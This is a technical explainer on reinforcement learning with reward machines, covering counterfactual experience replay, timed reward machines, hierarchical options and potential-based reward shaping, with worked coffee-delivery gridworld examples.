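The method also adds a counter for visits to accepting states, and the reward depends on the environment state, the automaton state and the counter. After each step, the agent generates a copy of the experience for every automaton state, each with a counter value. The counter does not affect the environment's dynamics, so the independence condition holds for any counter value as long as it holds for the automaton states. When it holds, the copies follow the true transition probabilities of the product MDP, and any off-policy algorithm that converges to the optimum still does so when they are added. This guarantee assumes that the agent observes the full environment state, so the corridor door would break it just as it breaks CRM.

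Shao tested the method on a gate that opens with some probability, the slippery Frozen Lake grid and an office world, and reports better sample efficiency than existing methods. This result covers the whole algorithm, including its reward design, so it doesn't measure what the counterfactual copies contribute. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023), by Voloshin, Verma and Yue, also uses counterfactual experience for temporal-logic tasks, through a replay buffer.

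### Clocks

*About Time* introduces timed reward machines, which add clocks to the automaton. A transition can have a guard such as "clock y is at most 14", and the agent chooses both an action and how long to wait before taking it. The memory then consists of the automaton state and all the clock readings. In one of the paper's Taxi tasks, the automaton has six states, and even whole-number clocks give 102 combinations of state and clock readings. Copying each step to every combination, with every possible waiting time, would be slow.

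The paper therefore considers only clock readings close to the real ones, with no clock off by more than a fixed radius (typically less than 5), and only waiting times that satisfy the guard of some transition. Suppose a taxi must pick up its passenger by y = 14, and the pick-up takes 1 unit of time. The real agent arrives at y = 10, waits for 2 units and finishes at 13. A copy that arrives at y = 12 can wait for at most 1 unit, and one that arrives at 13 can't wait at all. The agent recomputes the reward and the discounting for each copy, because a longer wait lowers the reward and delays everything that follows.

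These copies change part of the action, which CRM never does. They are valid only if waiting has no effect on the environment. *About Time* assumes this in its product MDP, where the probability of s′ depends on the action but not on the delay before it. That assumption is reasonable for a taxi on an otherwise empty grid. In the traffic task above, cars keep arriving while the agent waits, so a copy with a different delay would have the wrong queue lengths.

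To measure the effect of the timing copies alone, the experiments varied the clocks and delays but not the automaton state. They covered Taxi and a version of Frozen Lake in which actions succeed with probability 0.8, with 10 runs of up to 300,000 steps per condition. The copies gave significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in both environments, with both whole-number and real-valued clocks. In the real-valued case, the algorithm groups clock readings that no guard distinguishes and records which whole-number point the clocks are close to. The copies vary these groups and points.

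The agents kept only the 15 copies with the highest rewards from each step. This saves computation, but if the reward depends on where the agent lands, it again selects copies by their outcome and could favour lucky transitions. The paper's convergence theorem for whole-number clocks applies to Q-learning on the product, and its proof doesn't cover this selection.

In reward machines for continuous-time MDPs, by contrast, the environment determines how long each transition takes, and the machine has no guards on time. The duration is part of the outcome, like s′, so a copy must keep the observed duration, and the independence condition must cover duration too. If a robot walks more slowly when carrying coffee but ends up in the same cells, copies from steps without coffee will be discounted incorrectly, even though their destinations are right.

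### Counters, stacks and several goals

A machine with a counter or a stack has unlimited memory, so the agent can't make a copy of each experience for every possible memory content. The usual solution is to make copies only for memory contents the agent has already seen. Suppose a robot has to deliver as many coffees as there were orders, and it has so far seen between zero and three outstanding orders. Each step trains the values for zero, one, two and three. The first time four orders come in, the agent has no values for that count, although most of what it needs to do is the same.

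This restriction doesn't bias a table of values, because the agent knows before it takes the step which contents it has seen. But it stops CRM from learning about situations the agent has never been in. In the coffee task, a walk to the office without coffee was useful because the agent had never held any. With a stack, the copies become useful only after ordinary exploration has produced varied contents, and deep stacks may take a long time to appear.

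Tasks with several objectives, such as finishing quickly and using little energy, can give each transition a vector of rewards instead of a single number. This doesn't affect the independence condition, which concerns only s′. Each copy carries the reward vector for its automaton state, and an agent that stores these vectors can later reweight the objectives without collecting the steps again. If each objective has its own automaton, the number of joint states is the product of the automata's sizes, so three automata with five states each require 125 copies per step.

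An agent can also combine counterfactual experience with hindsight experience replay, which relabels the goal. If it stores each step once with the original goal and once with a goal it actually reached, then copies both for each of the |U| automaton states, it gets 2|U| versions of the step. This is valid only if the goal, like the automaton state, doesn't affect the environment's dynamics. Moving a target marker on the floor leaves the robot's movements unchanged. But if the goal is to push a particular box, and choosing it puts that box in the robot's way, steps recorded with one goal are not fair samples for another.

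## How are options built from an automaton, and what do they cost?

With CRM the agent learns more from each step, but it still treats the task as one long problem, so the value of the final reward has to spread backwards through every stage. The automaton also divides the task into stages. Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed alongside CRM, turns each edge of the automaton into a short task with its own reward, and separately learns which short task to do next.

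### One option per edge

An option is a policy that the agent follows for several steps. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

HRM creates an option u→v for each pair of automaton states where some set of events moves the automaton from u to v. If some events leave the automaton in u, there is also an option u→u. The agent can start u→v in any environment state while the automaton is in u. The option stops when the automaton leaves u, even if it moves to a state other than v, or when the episode ends. Since u stays the same while the option runs, the option's policy needs only the environment state s as input.

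The option is trained on its own reward. On every step it receives whatever the reward machine outputs in u, plus a bonus r⁺ if the step moves the automaton to v, or a penalty r⁻ if the step moves it to any other new state. Options of the form u→u receive only the machine's reward. In their gridworlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues set r⁺ to 1 and r⁻ to 0. A wrong exit is still discouraged, because it ends the option before it can earn the bonus.

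*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) contrasts the options framework with goal-conditioned hierarchies, in which a high-level "manager" picks subgoals and receives the task reward, while a low-level "worker" receives a separate pseudo-reward for progress towards the current subgoal. HRM has the formal parts of the options framework, but its bonus works like a worker's pseudo-reward.

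### Learning at two levels

Each option has its own table of values Q_{u→v}(s, a). After every step, the agent relabels the experience as in CRM, but makes one copy per edge instead of one per automaton state. It uses these copies to update every option's table, including those of options it isn't running. If the step would have taken the automaton out of u, or if it ended the episode, the target is the option's training reward alone. Otherwise the agent adds γ max Q_{u→v}(s′, a′) to that reward.

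An option's target leaves out the value of continuing from a new automaton state, which CRM and QRM targets include, so nothing that happens after the automaton leaves u can affect the option's policy.

The high-level policy has a table Q(s, u, v) for the value of starting option u→v in environment state s. Suppose an option runs for k steps, during which the machine outputs the rewards r₁ to r_k, and stops in s′ with the automaton in u′. The agent then moves Q(s, u, v) towards

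r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ max Q(s′, u′, v′),

where the maximum is over the options that start in u′. If the task is over, the last term disappears. The bonuses don't appear in this target, so the high-level policy judges options by the real reward. The factor γᵏ accounts for the time an option takes. With γ = 0.9, an option that earns nothing itself but takes five steps to reach a state worth 0.73 has a value of 0.9⁵ × 0.73 = 0.43. Early in training these values are unreliable, because they describe options that have not yet learned to reach their targets.

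### The coffee-and-mail machine

Suppose the agent has to bring coffee and mail to the office and may pick them up in either order. The automaton is in u₀ when the agent has neither, u₁ when it has only coffee, u₂ when it has only mail and u₃ when it has both. Toro Icarte and colleagues count nine options for this automaton.

| Option | Short task |
|---|---|
| u₀→u₁ | Get coffee before getting mail |
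| u₀→u₂ | Get mail before getting coffee |
| u₁→u₃ | Get mail, already having coffee |
| u₂→u₃ | Get coffee, already having mail |
| u₃→end | Take both to the office |
| u₀→u₀, u₁→u₁, u₂→u₂, u₃→u₃ | Stay in the same automaton state (four options) |

Toro Icarte and colleagues left the last four options out of their experiments because no optimal high-level policy in their domains would need them. Deciding which options to leave out takes some knowledge of the task and its environment. In the office, u₀→u₀ never receives a reward, so it has nothing to learn. u₃→u₃ receives the machine's reward of 1 for a delivery and would learn the same behaviour as u₃→end. But if a machine rewarded a robot for every minute it spent in a charging area, staying in the same automaton state could be optimal.

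If breaking a decoration ends the task, each of the four states also has an edge to a failure state, which adds four options for breaking decorations. Toro Icarte and colleagues left these options out too. The agent can identify them from the automaton alone because they lead to a terminal state and give no reward.

The better pick-up order depends on the floor plan and on where the agent starts, so neither order can be pruned using the automaton alone. The high-level policy takes the agent's position as input and can learn to fetch the closer item first. If the mail room lies on the shortest path to the coffee, the option u₀→u₁ learns a detour around it, because picking up mail would end the option without a bonus. The high-level policy can avoid this detour by choosing the mail first.

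With the pruned options, HRM makes five updates per step on this task, compared with four for CRM and one for the product baseline. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that a whole training run takes an average of 16.1 seconds for HRM, 11.9 for CRM and 2.5 for the baseline.

### Why learning starts fast

In the small coffee task from earlier, with the same learning rate and starting values, the coffee option receives its bonus the first time the agent steps left onto the coffee machine. That bonus raises the value of the move to 0.5. With CRM, the same move was worth only 0.046 after two complete deliveries.

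The delivery option also learns from a visit to the office without coffee. Its target for the final move is 2, the machine's reward plus the bonus, so the value of that move rises from 0 to 1. The agent can therefore start learning the two legs in separate episodes and in either order. Once the coffee option works, the agent reaches the coffee in almost every episode and can spend the rest of its time exploring the second leg.

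The advantage grows with the number of legs. In the robot task with a line of points, HRM gives a bonus at every point, while CRM's copies don't bring the first reward any sooner. The high-level policy's problem is also easy because it chooses once per leg instead of once per step. In most of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on a worse policy.

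### Two coffee machines

Suppose the office building has two coffee machines. The near one is 3 steps from the agent and 10 steps from the office. The far one is 5 steps from the agent and 4 steps from the office. A reward on step n is discounted n − 1 times, so with γ = 0.9 the two routes compare as follows.

| | Near machine | Far machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from coffee to office | 10 | 4 |
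| Steps in total | 13 | 9 |
| Value of the coffee bonus at the start | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 |
| Value of the delivery at the start | 0.9¹² = 0.28 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 |

The coffee option goes to the near machine because its only reward is the bonus for reaching coffee, and it gets that bonus sooner there. This is the correct solution to the short task, so more training only reinforces it. The high-level policy may learn that the near machine is a poor place to start the second leg, but it can't correct the mistake, because the only useful option in u₀ is "get coffee" and that option's policy determines which machine the agent visits.

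The apparent size of the loss depends on the measure. With a discount factor of 0.9, four extra steps reduce the discounted value by about a third (0.9⁴ = 0.66), whether the best route takes 9 steps or 100. Toro Icarte and colleagues prefer to report average reward per step, which falls by 31 per cent if the agent takes 13 steps instead of 9, but by only 4 per cent if it takes 104 instead of 100.

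Options can provably converge and still have this loss. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, treat each edge of a reward machine as an option in tasks that never end, where the goal is the highest average reward per step. They take the option policies as given and prove that the mean squared error of the high-level values falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds of updates. The resulting policy is "hierarchically optimal", meaning that no other way of choosing between these options does better. Saha and colleagues note that optimality over all policies also requires each option to be optimal for its own sub-task. The example of the two coffee machines shows that even optimal options aren't enough if the sub-task is only to get coffee quickly.

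### When the loss disappears

If there is only one coffee machine and only the agent's position matters, every route to the coffee ends in the same situation. The rest of the task is then worth the same after any route, so the fastest route to the coffee is also the best one for the whole task.

However, an agent can arrive at the same location in different states, such as at different speeds. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot runs back and forth between two points. The options learn to reach each point at full speed, so the robot overshoots and has to brake before it can turn around. CRM learns to slow down in advance. In the task with a line of points, the robot always runs in the same direction, so arriving at each point at full speed is also a good start to the next leg, and the combined options are close to optimal.

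Penalties along the way can still cause the loss when there is a single entry point, because the option is trained to balance them against its bonus rather than the real value of reaching the target. Suppose a shortcut reaches the coffee in one step instead of four but incurs a penalty of 0.2. With a bonus of 1, the shortcut scores higher, at 0.8 against 0.73. If having coffee is really worth only 0.4, the longer route is better, at 0.29 against 0.2.

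### Rewarding an option for where it ends

The most direct remedy is to make the option's reward depend on where the option stops. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives each sub-task an "exit reward", which the agent receives when the sub-task ends. This reward can be zero in goal-conditioned hierarchies. For options, it can be the value that the higher level assigns to the state where the option stops, as in Liu and Jing's own two-level algorithm.

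If HRM's coffee option received this exit value in place of its bonus, the near machine would be worth 0.28 and the far one 0.43, so the option would correctly choose the far machine. Adding the exit value without removing the bonus would not correct the choice, because the near machine would still be worth slightly more, at 1.092 against 1.087.

Without the bonus, the legs are no longer independent problems. The coffee option has nothing to learn from until the agent knows something about the value of the office leg, so HRM loses much of its fast start. HRM also becomes very similar to QRM. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes QRM as learning one option per automaton state.

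One could also condition each option on the next subgoal, so that "get coffee, then go to the office" and "get coffee, then get mail" are different options with different exit values. This would add no options in the coffee-and-mail machine, because each of the first four useful edges is followed by only one useful edge. In a machine with more branches, the number of options would grow with the number of pairs of consecutive edges. Such an option also accounts for only one subgoal beyond its own, which may not be enough.

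*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* tests looking ahead at the higher level instead. An agent has to make a series of deliveries, each to a type of location, such as a shopping mall, and there can be several of each type. A stack holds the remaining deliveries. The option policies receive only the top symbol, while the high-level policy receives the top one, the top two or the whole stack. Giving the high-level policy two symbols rather than one led to faster convergence when the agents trained and were tested on eight deliveries, but made no clear difference when they trained on four and were tested on eight. Since the options don't receive the second symbol, they can't choose the mall that is closer to the next delivery. The same paper describes hierarchies of reward machines, a 2023 extension in which one machine can call another as a subroutine. This makes parts of a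 task easier to reuse, but a subroutine trained only to finish quickly would still have the problem of the two coffee machines.

Sometimes a finer set of events is enough. If the detectors distinguish the near coffee machine from the far one and the agent has a separate option for each, the high-level policy can compare 0.28 with 0.43 and choose the far machine. HRM would need a separate automaton state for each machine, because it has only one option for each pair of automaton states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues instead learn an option for each alternative condition on an edge, so two conditions that lead to the same automaton state can have separate options. Finer events help when there are a few distinct places to finish, but not when the important difference is continuous, like the running robot's speed.

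### The cost of committing to an option

HRM can also lose reward because the agent finishes an option before choosing another. Suppose the agent sets off for the coffee, slips on a wet floor and ends up next to the mail room. Getting the mail first would now be better, but the agent keeps heading for the coffee.

Liu and Jing separate two sources of this loss: acting with commitment, and training the high-level policy for commitment. They construct a gridworld with fixed low-level policies and a reward of -1 per step, and calculate the expected return for each combination.

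| | Commits until the sub-task ends | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy trained for commitment | −12 | −11 |
| High-level policy trained to choose at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first policy reconsider saves one step, and retraining it to act that way saves three more. For two-level hierarchies, Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step never makes performance worse if the high-level policy is optimal for the way it was trained. They still recommend committing to sub-tasks while collecting experience, because long, purposeful stretches of behaviour explore better. One of their methods commits to sub-tasks during collection but calculates the high-level targets as if the agent could switch at any step.

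Applying this to HRM requires changing training as well as deployment. HRM's high-level policy learns the value of an option only in states where the agent has started it, so it may have no useful values for a cell halfway to the coffee. Updating the high-level values after every action, known as intra-option learning, would fill these gaps. According to Saha and colleagues' analysis, the error bound grows linearly with the number of automaton states if the agent updates only when options end, and logarithmically if it updates after every action, provided the other constants in the bound stay the same.

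None of this helps with the two coffee machines. The agent has only one useful option in u₀, so it will select that option however often it chooses again.

### What the edges add to a list of subgoals

Much of HRM doesn't need an automaton. A programmer with only the list "coffee, mail, office" and a detector for each item could create three options, give each a bonus for reaching its subgoal, and train all three on every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues did something similar in 2018, using hand-picked options as a baseline for QRM.

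Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a similar method. They label the edges with logical formulas and learn one policy per formula, which they reuse wherever the formula recurs. If u₀→u₁ and u₂→u₃ both have the label "coffee", they share a policy, so the coffee-and-mail task needs three policies instead of HRM's five. Sharing is possible partly because the reward used to train each policy ignores the other edges. If the agent passes through the mail room on its way to the coffee, the running option stops and the high-level policy chooses again, but the coffee policy's reward treats the move as an ordinary step and so gives no incentive to learn HRM's detour.

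Unlike the list, the edges show which subgoals are useful at each stage, so an agent that already has coffee doesn't have to learn by trial that getting more is pointless. They also allow subgoals to be completed in different orders. In a Minecraft-like crafting game, the tasks were originally described as fixed sequences, such as "get iron, get wood, use factory" for making a bridge. When Toro Icarte and colleagues rewrote the ten tasks as reward machines, they could relax the order in six of them, so the agent can fetch the closer material first.

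Edges also show the agent what to avoid. In one of the coloured-ball tasks, it has to touch red, green and blue in that order and fails if it touches any other ball along the way. The list "red, green, blue" doesn't contain this rule, and a policy for touching green that ignores the other balls would often fail.

The fast start comes mainly from the bonuses and from training every option on every step. A list of subgoals is enough for both. Toro Icarte and colleagues' later experiments compare HRM with CRM and the product baseline but not with hand-picked options, so they don't measure how much the automaton's edges contribute beyond the subgoals.

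## How does distance to acceptance become a shaping reward?

HRM learns quickly because it gives the agent a bonus at every edge of the automaton. But the agent keeps those bonuses, so HRM can settle on the nearer of two coffee machines even when the farther one makes the whole trip shorter. Potential-based shaping also rewards progress through the automaton, but its rewards cancel over the episode, so they don't change which policy is best for the whole task.

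Extra rewards that don't cancel can do a lot of harm. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure motivated the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999).

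### Why the rewards cancel

A potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward of any MDP leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers Φ assigns. For a task with an automaton, the relevant MDP is the product MDP, so a state x is a pair (s, u) and Φ can depend on the automaton state.

The proof idea is a telescoping sum. If the agent passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the shaping rewards add

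(γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)) + γ(γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)) + γ²(γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)) + …

to its return. The γΦ(x₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(x₁) that comes from the second, and so on down the line. After n steps only

γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀)

remains. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends in a terminal state with potential 0, the first term is exactly zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the agent started. With two coffee machines, the near one is still worth 0.28 and the far one 0.43, each minus the same constant.

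Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is some environment and task in which it changes the optimal policy. A designer who knows the automaton but not the environment therefore has good reason to use potential-based shaping.

### What happens when the episode ends

The argument holds only if γⁿΦ(xₙ) is zero at the end of the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore set the potential of every terminal state to zero. They note that the theorem doesn't allow one potential for delivering the coffee and a lower one for breaking a decoration. If the potentials differed, the difference would remain in the agent's total reward.

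Giving all terminal states the same potential can still change which behavior is best if that potential isn't zero. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, both endings have potential 1, and delivery takes 12 steps, while the agent can break a decoration on its first. Leaving out the constant −Φ(x₀), breaking the decoration earns 0.9 and delivering earns 0.9¹¹ + 0.9¹² = 0.60, so the shaped agent should break the decoration. In the mathematical version of the problem, the agent stays in the terminal state forever and collects small negative shaping rewards that cancel the surplus from the terminal potential. A program that stops the episode never adds those rewards. Setting the terminal potential to zero fixes this because it leaves no surplus to cancel.

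Time limits cause the same trouble, because they stop the episode in an ordinary state whose potential usually isn't zero. Discounting can make the effect tiny. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 100 steps, it reduces the last potential to less than a ten-thousandth of its value. With γ = 0.99 and 250 steps, the settings Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used in their office experiments, about 8 per cent remains, and without discounting all of it does.

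The undiscounted case arises in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022). The agent earns a fixed reward if it completes the task before a deadline, plus shaping rewards for getting closer to completion. Suppose completion is worth 10. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends up 10 cells away scores 5 − 5 = 0 on average, while one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise stops one cell short scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. The shaped reward therefore favours the second policy, although it succeeds less often. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem for the claim that the best policy under shaping still has the highest probability of success, but their potential function is zero only in accepting states, so the claim doesn't follow for episodes that run out of time.

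One simple repair is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, as Grześ (2017) recommends in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Another is for the learner to include the value of the next state in its last target when the time limit ends an episode, as if the episode had continued.

### Two ways to compute the potential

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential by treating the automaton itself as a small MDP. Its states are the automaton states, and its "actions" are the possible sets of events. Choosing a set of events σ moves the automaton along the matching edge and earns the reward on that edge. Value iteration starts with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeats

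v(u) ← max over σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ))]

until nothing changes. This takes almost no time, since the automaton has only a handful of states, and it uses no experience from the environment. It works only for simple reward machines, because in a general one the reward also depends on the environment state and the action.

For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the best event in u₁ is reaching the office, so v(u₁) = 1. The best event in u₀ is reaching the coffee machine, which gives no reward and leads to u₁, so v(u₀) = 0.9.

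This calculation assumes that the agent can make any event happen on its next step. The resulting values are upper bounds on the agent's true values, because value iteration covers every sequence of events the agent can bring about in the building, along with many impossible ones. In the small version of the office, where the shortest solution takes four steps, the agent's true value at the start is 0.9³ = 0.73, compared with the automaton's 0.9.

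The other method counts edges along the shortest path to acceptance in the automaton. If the only reward is 1 at acceptance, this orders states the same way as value iteration, because v(u) = γᵈ⁻¹ for a state d edges from acceptance. The two differ when the machine also rewards intermediate steps, which the edge count ignores.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compare two measures of distance to acceptance: the shortest path and the longest path that never repeats an automaton state. The two differ in their version of the coffee task because the coffee machine and the office sometimes occupy the same cell, which gives the automaton a direct edge from u₀ to acceptance as well as the route through u₁. By the shortest path, u₀ and u₁ are both one edge from acceptance, so fetching coffee counts as no progress. By the longest path, u₀ is two edges away and u₁ is one.

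Let the potential be 4 minus the distance, and let γ = 0.99. With shortest paths, the shaping reward for fetching the coffee is 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. With longest paths, it is 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. In a building where the coffee machine and the office are in different cells, the shortest-path agent gets a small penalty for taking the only possible route. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say this is why agents learned faster with the longest-path potential. That potential was easy to compute in their office tasks because the automata had no cycles, but finding the longest such path in a large automaton with many cycles can be very slow.

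### The coffee task with negative and positive potentials

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the values 0.9 and 1 and use their negatives as potentials, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1. The table shows the total reward per step for this choice and for the more obvious Φ = v, including the task reward of 1 for delivery. "Walking" means any step that leaves the automaton state unchanged.

| Step | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
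|---|---|---|
| Walking without coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Fetching coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Walking with coffee | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delivering coffee | 2 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 1 | −1 |

The four policies compared here rank the same in all three versions of the task, even though the column for Φ = −v gives the agent 0.9 for breaking a decoration and nothing for fetching coffee. An agent that walks around forever without coffee also earns 0.9 in total (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + …), and so does one that fetches the coffee but never delivers it. The shortest route earns 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2 on its four steps, or 1.63 after discounting, which is the original 0.73 plus 0.9. Under Φ = v, the same four policies earn −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and 0.73 − 0.9 = −0.17.

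Toro Icarte and colleagues write that the negation encourages the agent to move towards completion, because walking earns 0.1 with coffee and only 0.09 without. But the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum, so no policy gains relative to another, and the difference can't be an incentive in the usual sense. If shaping helps, it must do so by changing how the agent learns before it reaches the optimum.

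### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a shaped Q-learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose Q-values start higher by Φ.

To see this, write Q′ for the shaped learner's table and define Q = Q′ + Φ, adding the same Φ(x) to every action in state x. The shaped learner moves Q′(x, a) by a fraction of the error

r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) + γ max Q′(x′, a′) − Q′(x, a).

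Substituting Q − Φ for Q′ makes all the potentials cancel, leaving

r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a),

which is the ordinary Q-learning error. So Q follows the updates of an unshaped learner. Both learners also choose the same actions, because adding Φ(x) to every action in x doesn't change which is highest. The result extends to CRM as long as each copy carries the shaping reward for its own automaton state.

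The sign and size of the potential therefore matter only in combination with the initial Q-values. Each cell below gives the equivalent initial Q-values, first without coffee and then with it.

| Potential | Table starts at 0 | Table starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| −v | −0.9 and −1 | 1.1 and 1 |
| v | 0.9 and 1 | 2.9 and 3 |
| v − 2 | −1.1 and −1 | 0.9 and 1 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues started every value at 2, so their shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one that starts at 1.1 without coffee and 1 with it. Starting too high encourages exploration, but the learner then has to lower its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, updating every move once lowers a uniform estimate by 5 per cent, so an unshaped learner needs 14 rounds of updates to get from 2 to below 1. Shaping with −v avoids most of those rounds. This is a plausible reason shaping helped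 in their gridworlds, and it has little to do with guiding the agent towards coffee.

The negated potential initially makes the agent rate fetching the coffee slightly below walking around. In the equivalent unshaped table, the first target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for fetching coffee and 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 for walking. An unshaped learner that starts at 1 everywhere would have almost the same advantage without this small bias. Toro Icarte and colleagues' gridworld results don't include such a learner, so we can't use them to separate the benefit of the automaton's structure from that of a lower starting value.

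If the table had started at 0, the negated potential would have been a poor choice. The first time the agent broke a decoration without coffee, the value of that move would rise from 0 to 0.45, while the value of an ordinary step would rise to only 0.045. Until the agent discovered a delivery, its highest-valued moves would often lead to decorations. The agent would waste many short episodes before its estimates became correct.

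The positive potential suits a value table that starts at 0. The equivalent starting values, 0.9 without coffee and 1 with it, are the automaton's upper bounds, so the learner is optimistic about everything it hasn't tried, but only as far as the automaton justifies. If the value table starts at 2, the same potential makes the excess optimism worse. The last row of the table above corrects this by subtracting 2 from v, which brings the equivalent starting values back to 0.9 and 1. Fetching coffee then earns a shaping reward of 0.2, and walking without it earns 0.11.

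Subtracting a constant from the potential doesn't change how it ranks the automaton states. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive how to choose this constant for given rewards and starting values. They recommend shifting the potential particularly in deep learning, where changing the network's initial outputs is awkward.

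A similar equivalence holds for neural networks. Shaping a DQN has the same effect as adding Φ(u) to the network's output and training it on the original reward. The network then only has to learn the difference between the true value and Φ(u), which is easier if Φ is a good estimate but not obviously easier otherwise. For PPO, shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the critic's estimates of future reward. Shaping therefore works with on-policy learners, unlike counterfactual copies, and an experimenter can add the same rewards when training a recurrent agent.

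### Why shaping can weaken an option

The cancellation holds for a policy that covers the whole task, but it can fail for HRM's options because an option stops in a state whose potential isn't zero.

Take the coffee option, with its bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the shaped reward replaces the machine's reward in the option's training. With Φ = −v, an option policy that never finds coffee earns 0.9 from walking. One that reaches the coffee on step n earns

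0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

If the coffee is three steps away, success is worth only 0.08 more than failure, compared with 0.81 more without shaping. The option still has the right optimal policy, but the difference in value that distinguishes it is a tenth as large. With Φ = v, the leftover term has the opposite sign, and the advantage of reaching the coffee nearly doubles to 1.9 × 0.81 = 1.54.

Toro Icarte and colleagues report that shaping usually made HRM worse and say they are not certain why. The weaker signal may explain it. One could test this by setting the potential to zero whenever an option stops, or by applying shaping only to the high-level policy.

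### When every step earns the same shaping reward

Shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy may still not speed up learning. Bahrpeyma treats policy preservation and learning speed as separate questions and notes that theory offers much less guidance on learning speed.

The main weakness of an automaton-based potential is that it ignores distance in the environment. Until the agent has coffee, every cell of the office has the same potential, so the agent gets the same shaping reward for stepping towards the coffee machine as for stepping away from it. The potential becomes informative only once the agent has reached the coffee, and reaching it for the first time may be the hardest part.

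Balakrishnan and colleagues give an extreme example in which an agent has to reach a corner region of a grid before a deadline. In a simplified version with four time steps, the automaton has states q₀ to q₃ to count the steps, an accepting state, and a rejecting state for missing the deadline. Each counting state has an edge straight to acceptance, so all four are at distance 1. A shaping method by Lavaei and colleagues (2020) uses only this distance, so it gives a reward of 0 on every step until the agent reaches the region. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that it performed identically to a sparse reward in this task.

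The distance can also mislead the agent. In another of their tasks, the agent must reach D after visiting either A and then B, or just C. The route through C uses fewer automaton edges, but walls make it much longer on the grid. Acceptance is two edges away at the start and still two after visiting A (B, then D), but only one after visiting C. A shaped agent therefore gets a reward for finding C and none for finding A. The theorem still guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but the early rewards draw the agent towards the worse branch, and the unshaped learner did better. Using the longest path instead would help only partly. The start would be three edges away, and A would bring the agent one edge closer and C two, so both branches would earn a reward but C's would still be larger.

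Lavaei and colleagues' method has a further problem that better distances wouldn't solve. As Balakrishnan and colleagues restate it, the method replaces the task reward with the potential difference instead of adding the two. On the coffee automaton, the potentials would be 0 at the start, κ/2 with coffee and 1 at acceptance, where κ is a constant the designer chooses. An agent that fetches coffee but runs out of time keeps κ/2. If κ is large, a policy that reliably gets the coffee can earn more reward than one that delivers it more often but sometimes fails early. A small κ reduces this risk but also weakens the guidance.

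### Adding distance in the environment

Balakrishnan and colleagues' own potential combines the automaton with geometry. They use a symbolic automaton, whose edges carry conditions on coordinates, such as "x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4", instead of named events. For each useful edge out of the current automaton state, they add the agent's distance to the region where the condition holds and the estimated distance from there through the remaining regions to the goal. The lowest total is the estimated distance to completion, and shaping rewards the agent for reducing it.

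On the small coffee grid, the agent starts one cell from the coffee machine, which is three cells from the office, so the estimate is 4. It falls to 3 when the agent reaches the coffee, then to 2, 1 and 0 along the shortest route. Without discounting, the shaping reward is 1 for every correct step and −1 for a step in the wrong direction.

For regions larger than one cell, the estimate uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other. The estimate can be too long if the agent leaves one region close to the next, and too short because it ignores walls. In the task with two branches, the agent didn't know where the walls were, but the potential was about equal for both branches, so it didn't push the agent towards C.

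This potential helped most when the regions were far apart. On a 25 by 25 grid with three regions to visit in order, agents learned nothing useful in 50,000 training rounds with either the sparse reward or the automaton-only potential, but found successful policies fairly quickly with the combined potential. To use it, the designer needs full access to the automaton and must also know where each event occurs and have a sensible measure of distance. For a robot that has to find a coffee machine in an unfamiliar building, getting this information may be most of the problem.

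### Tasks judged by average reward

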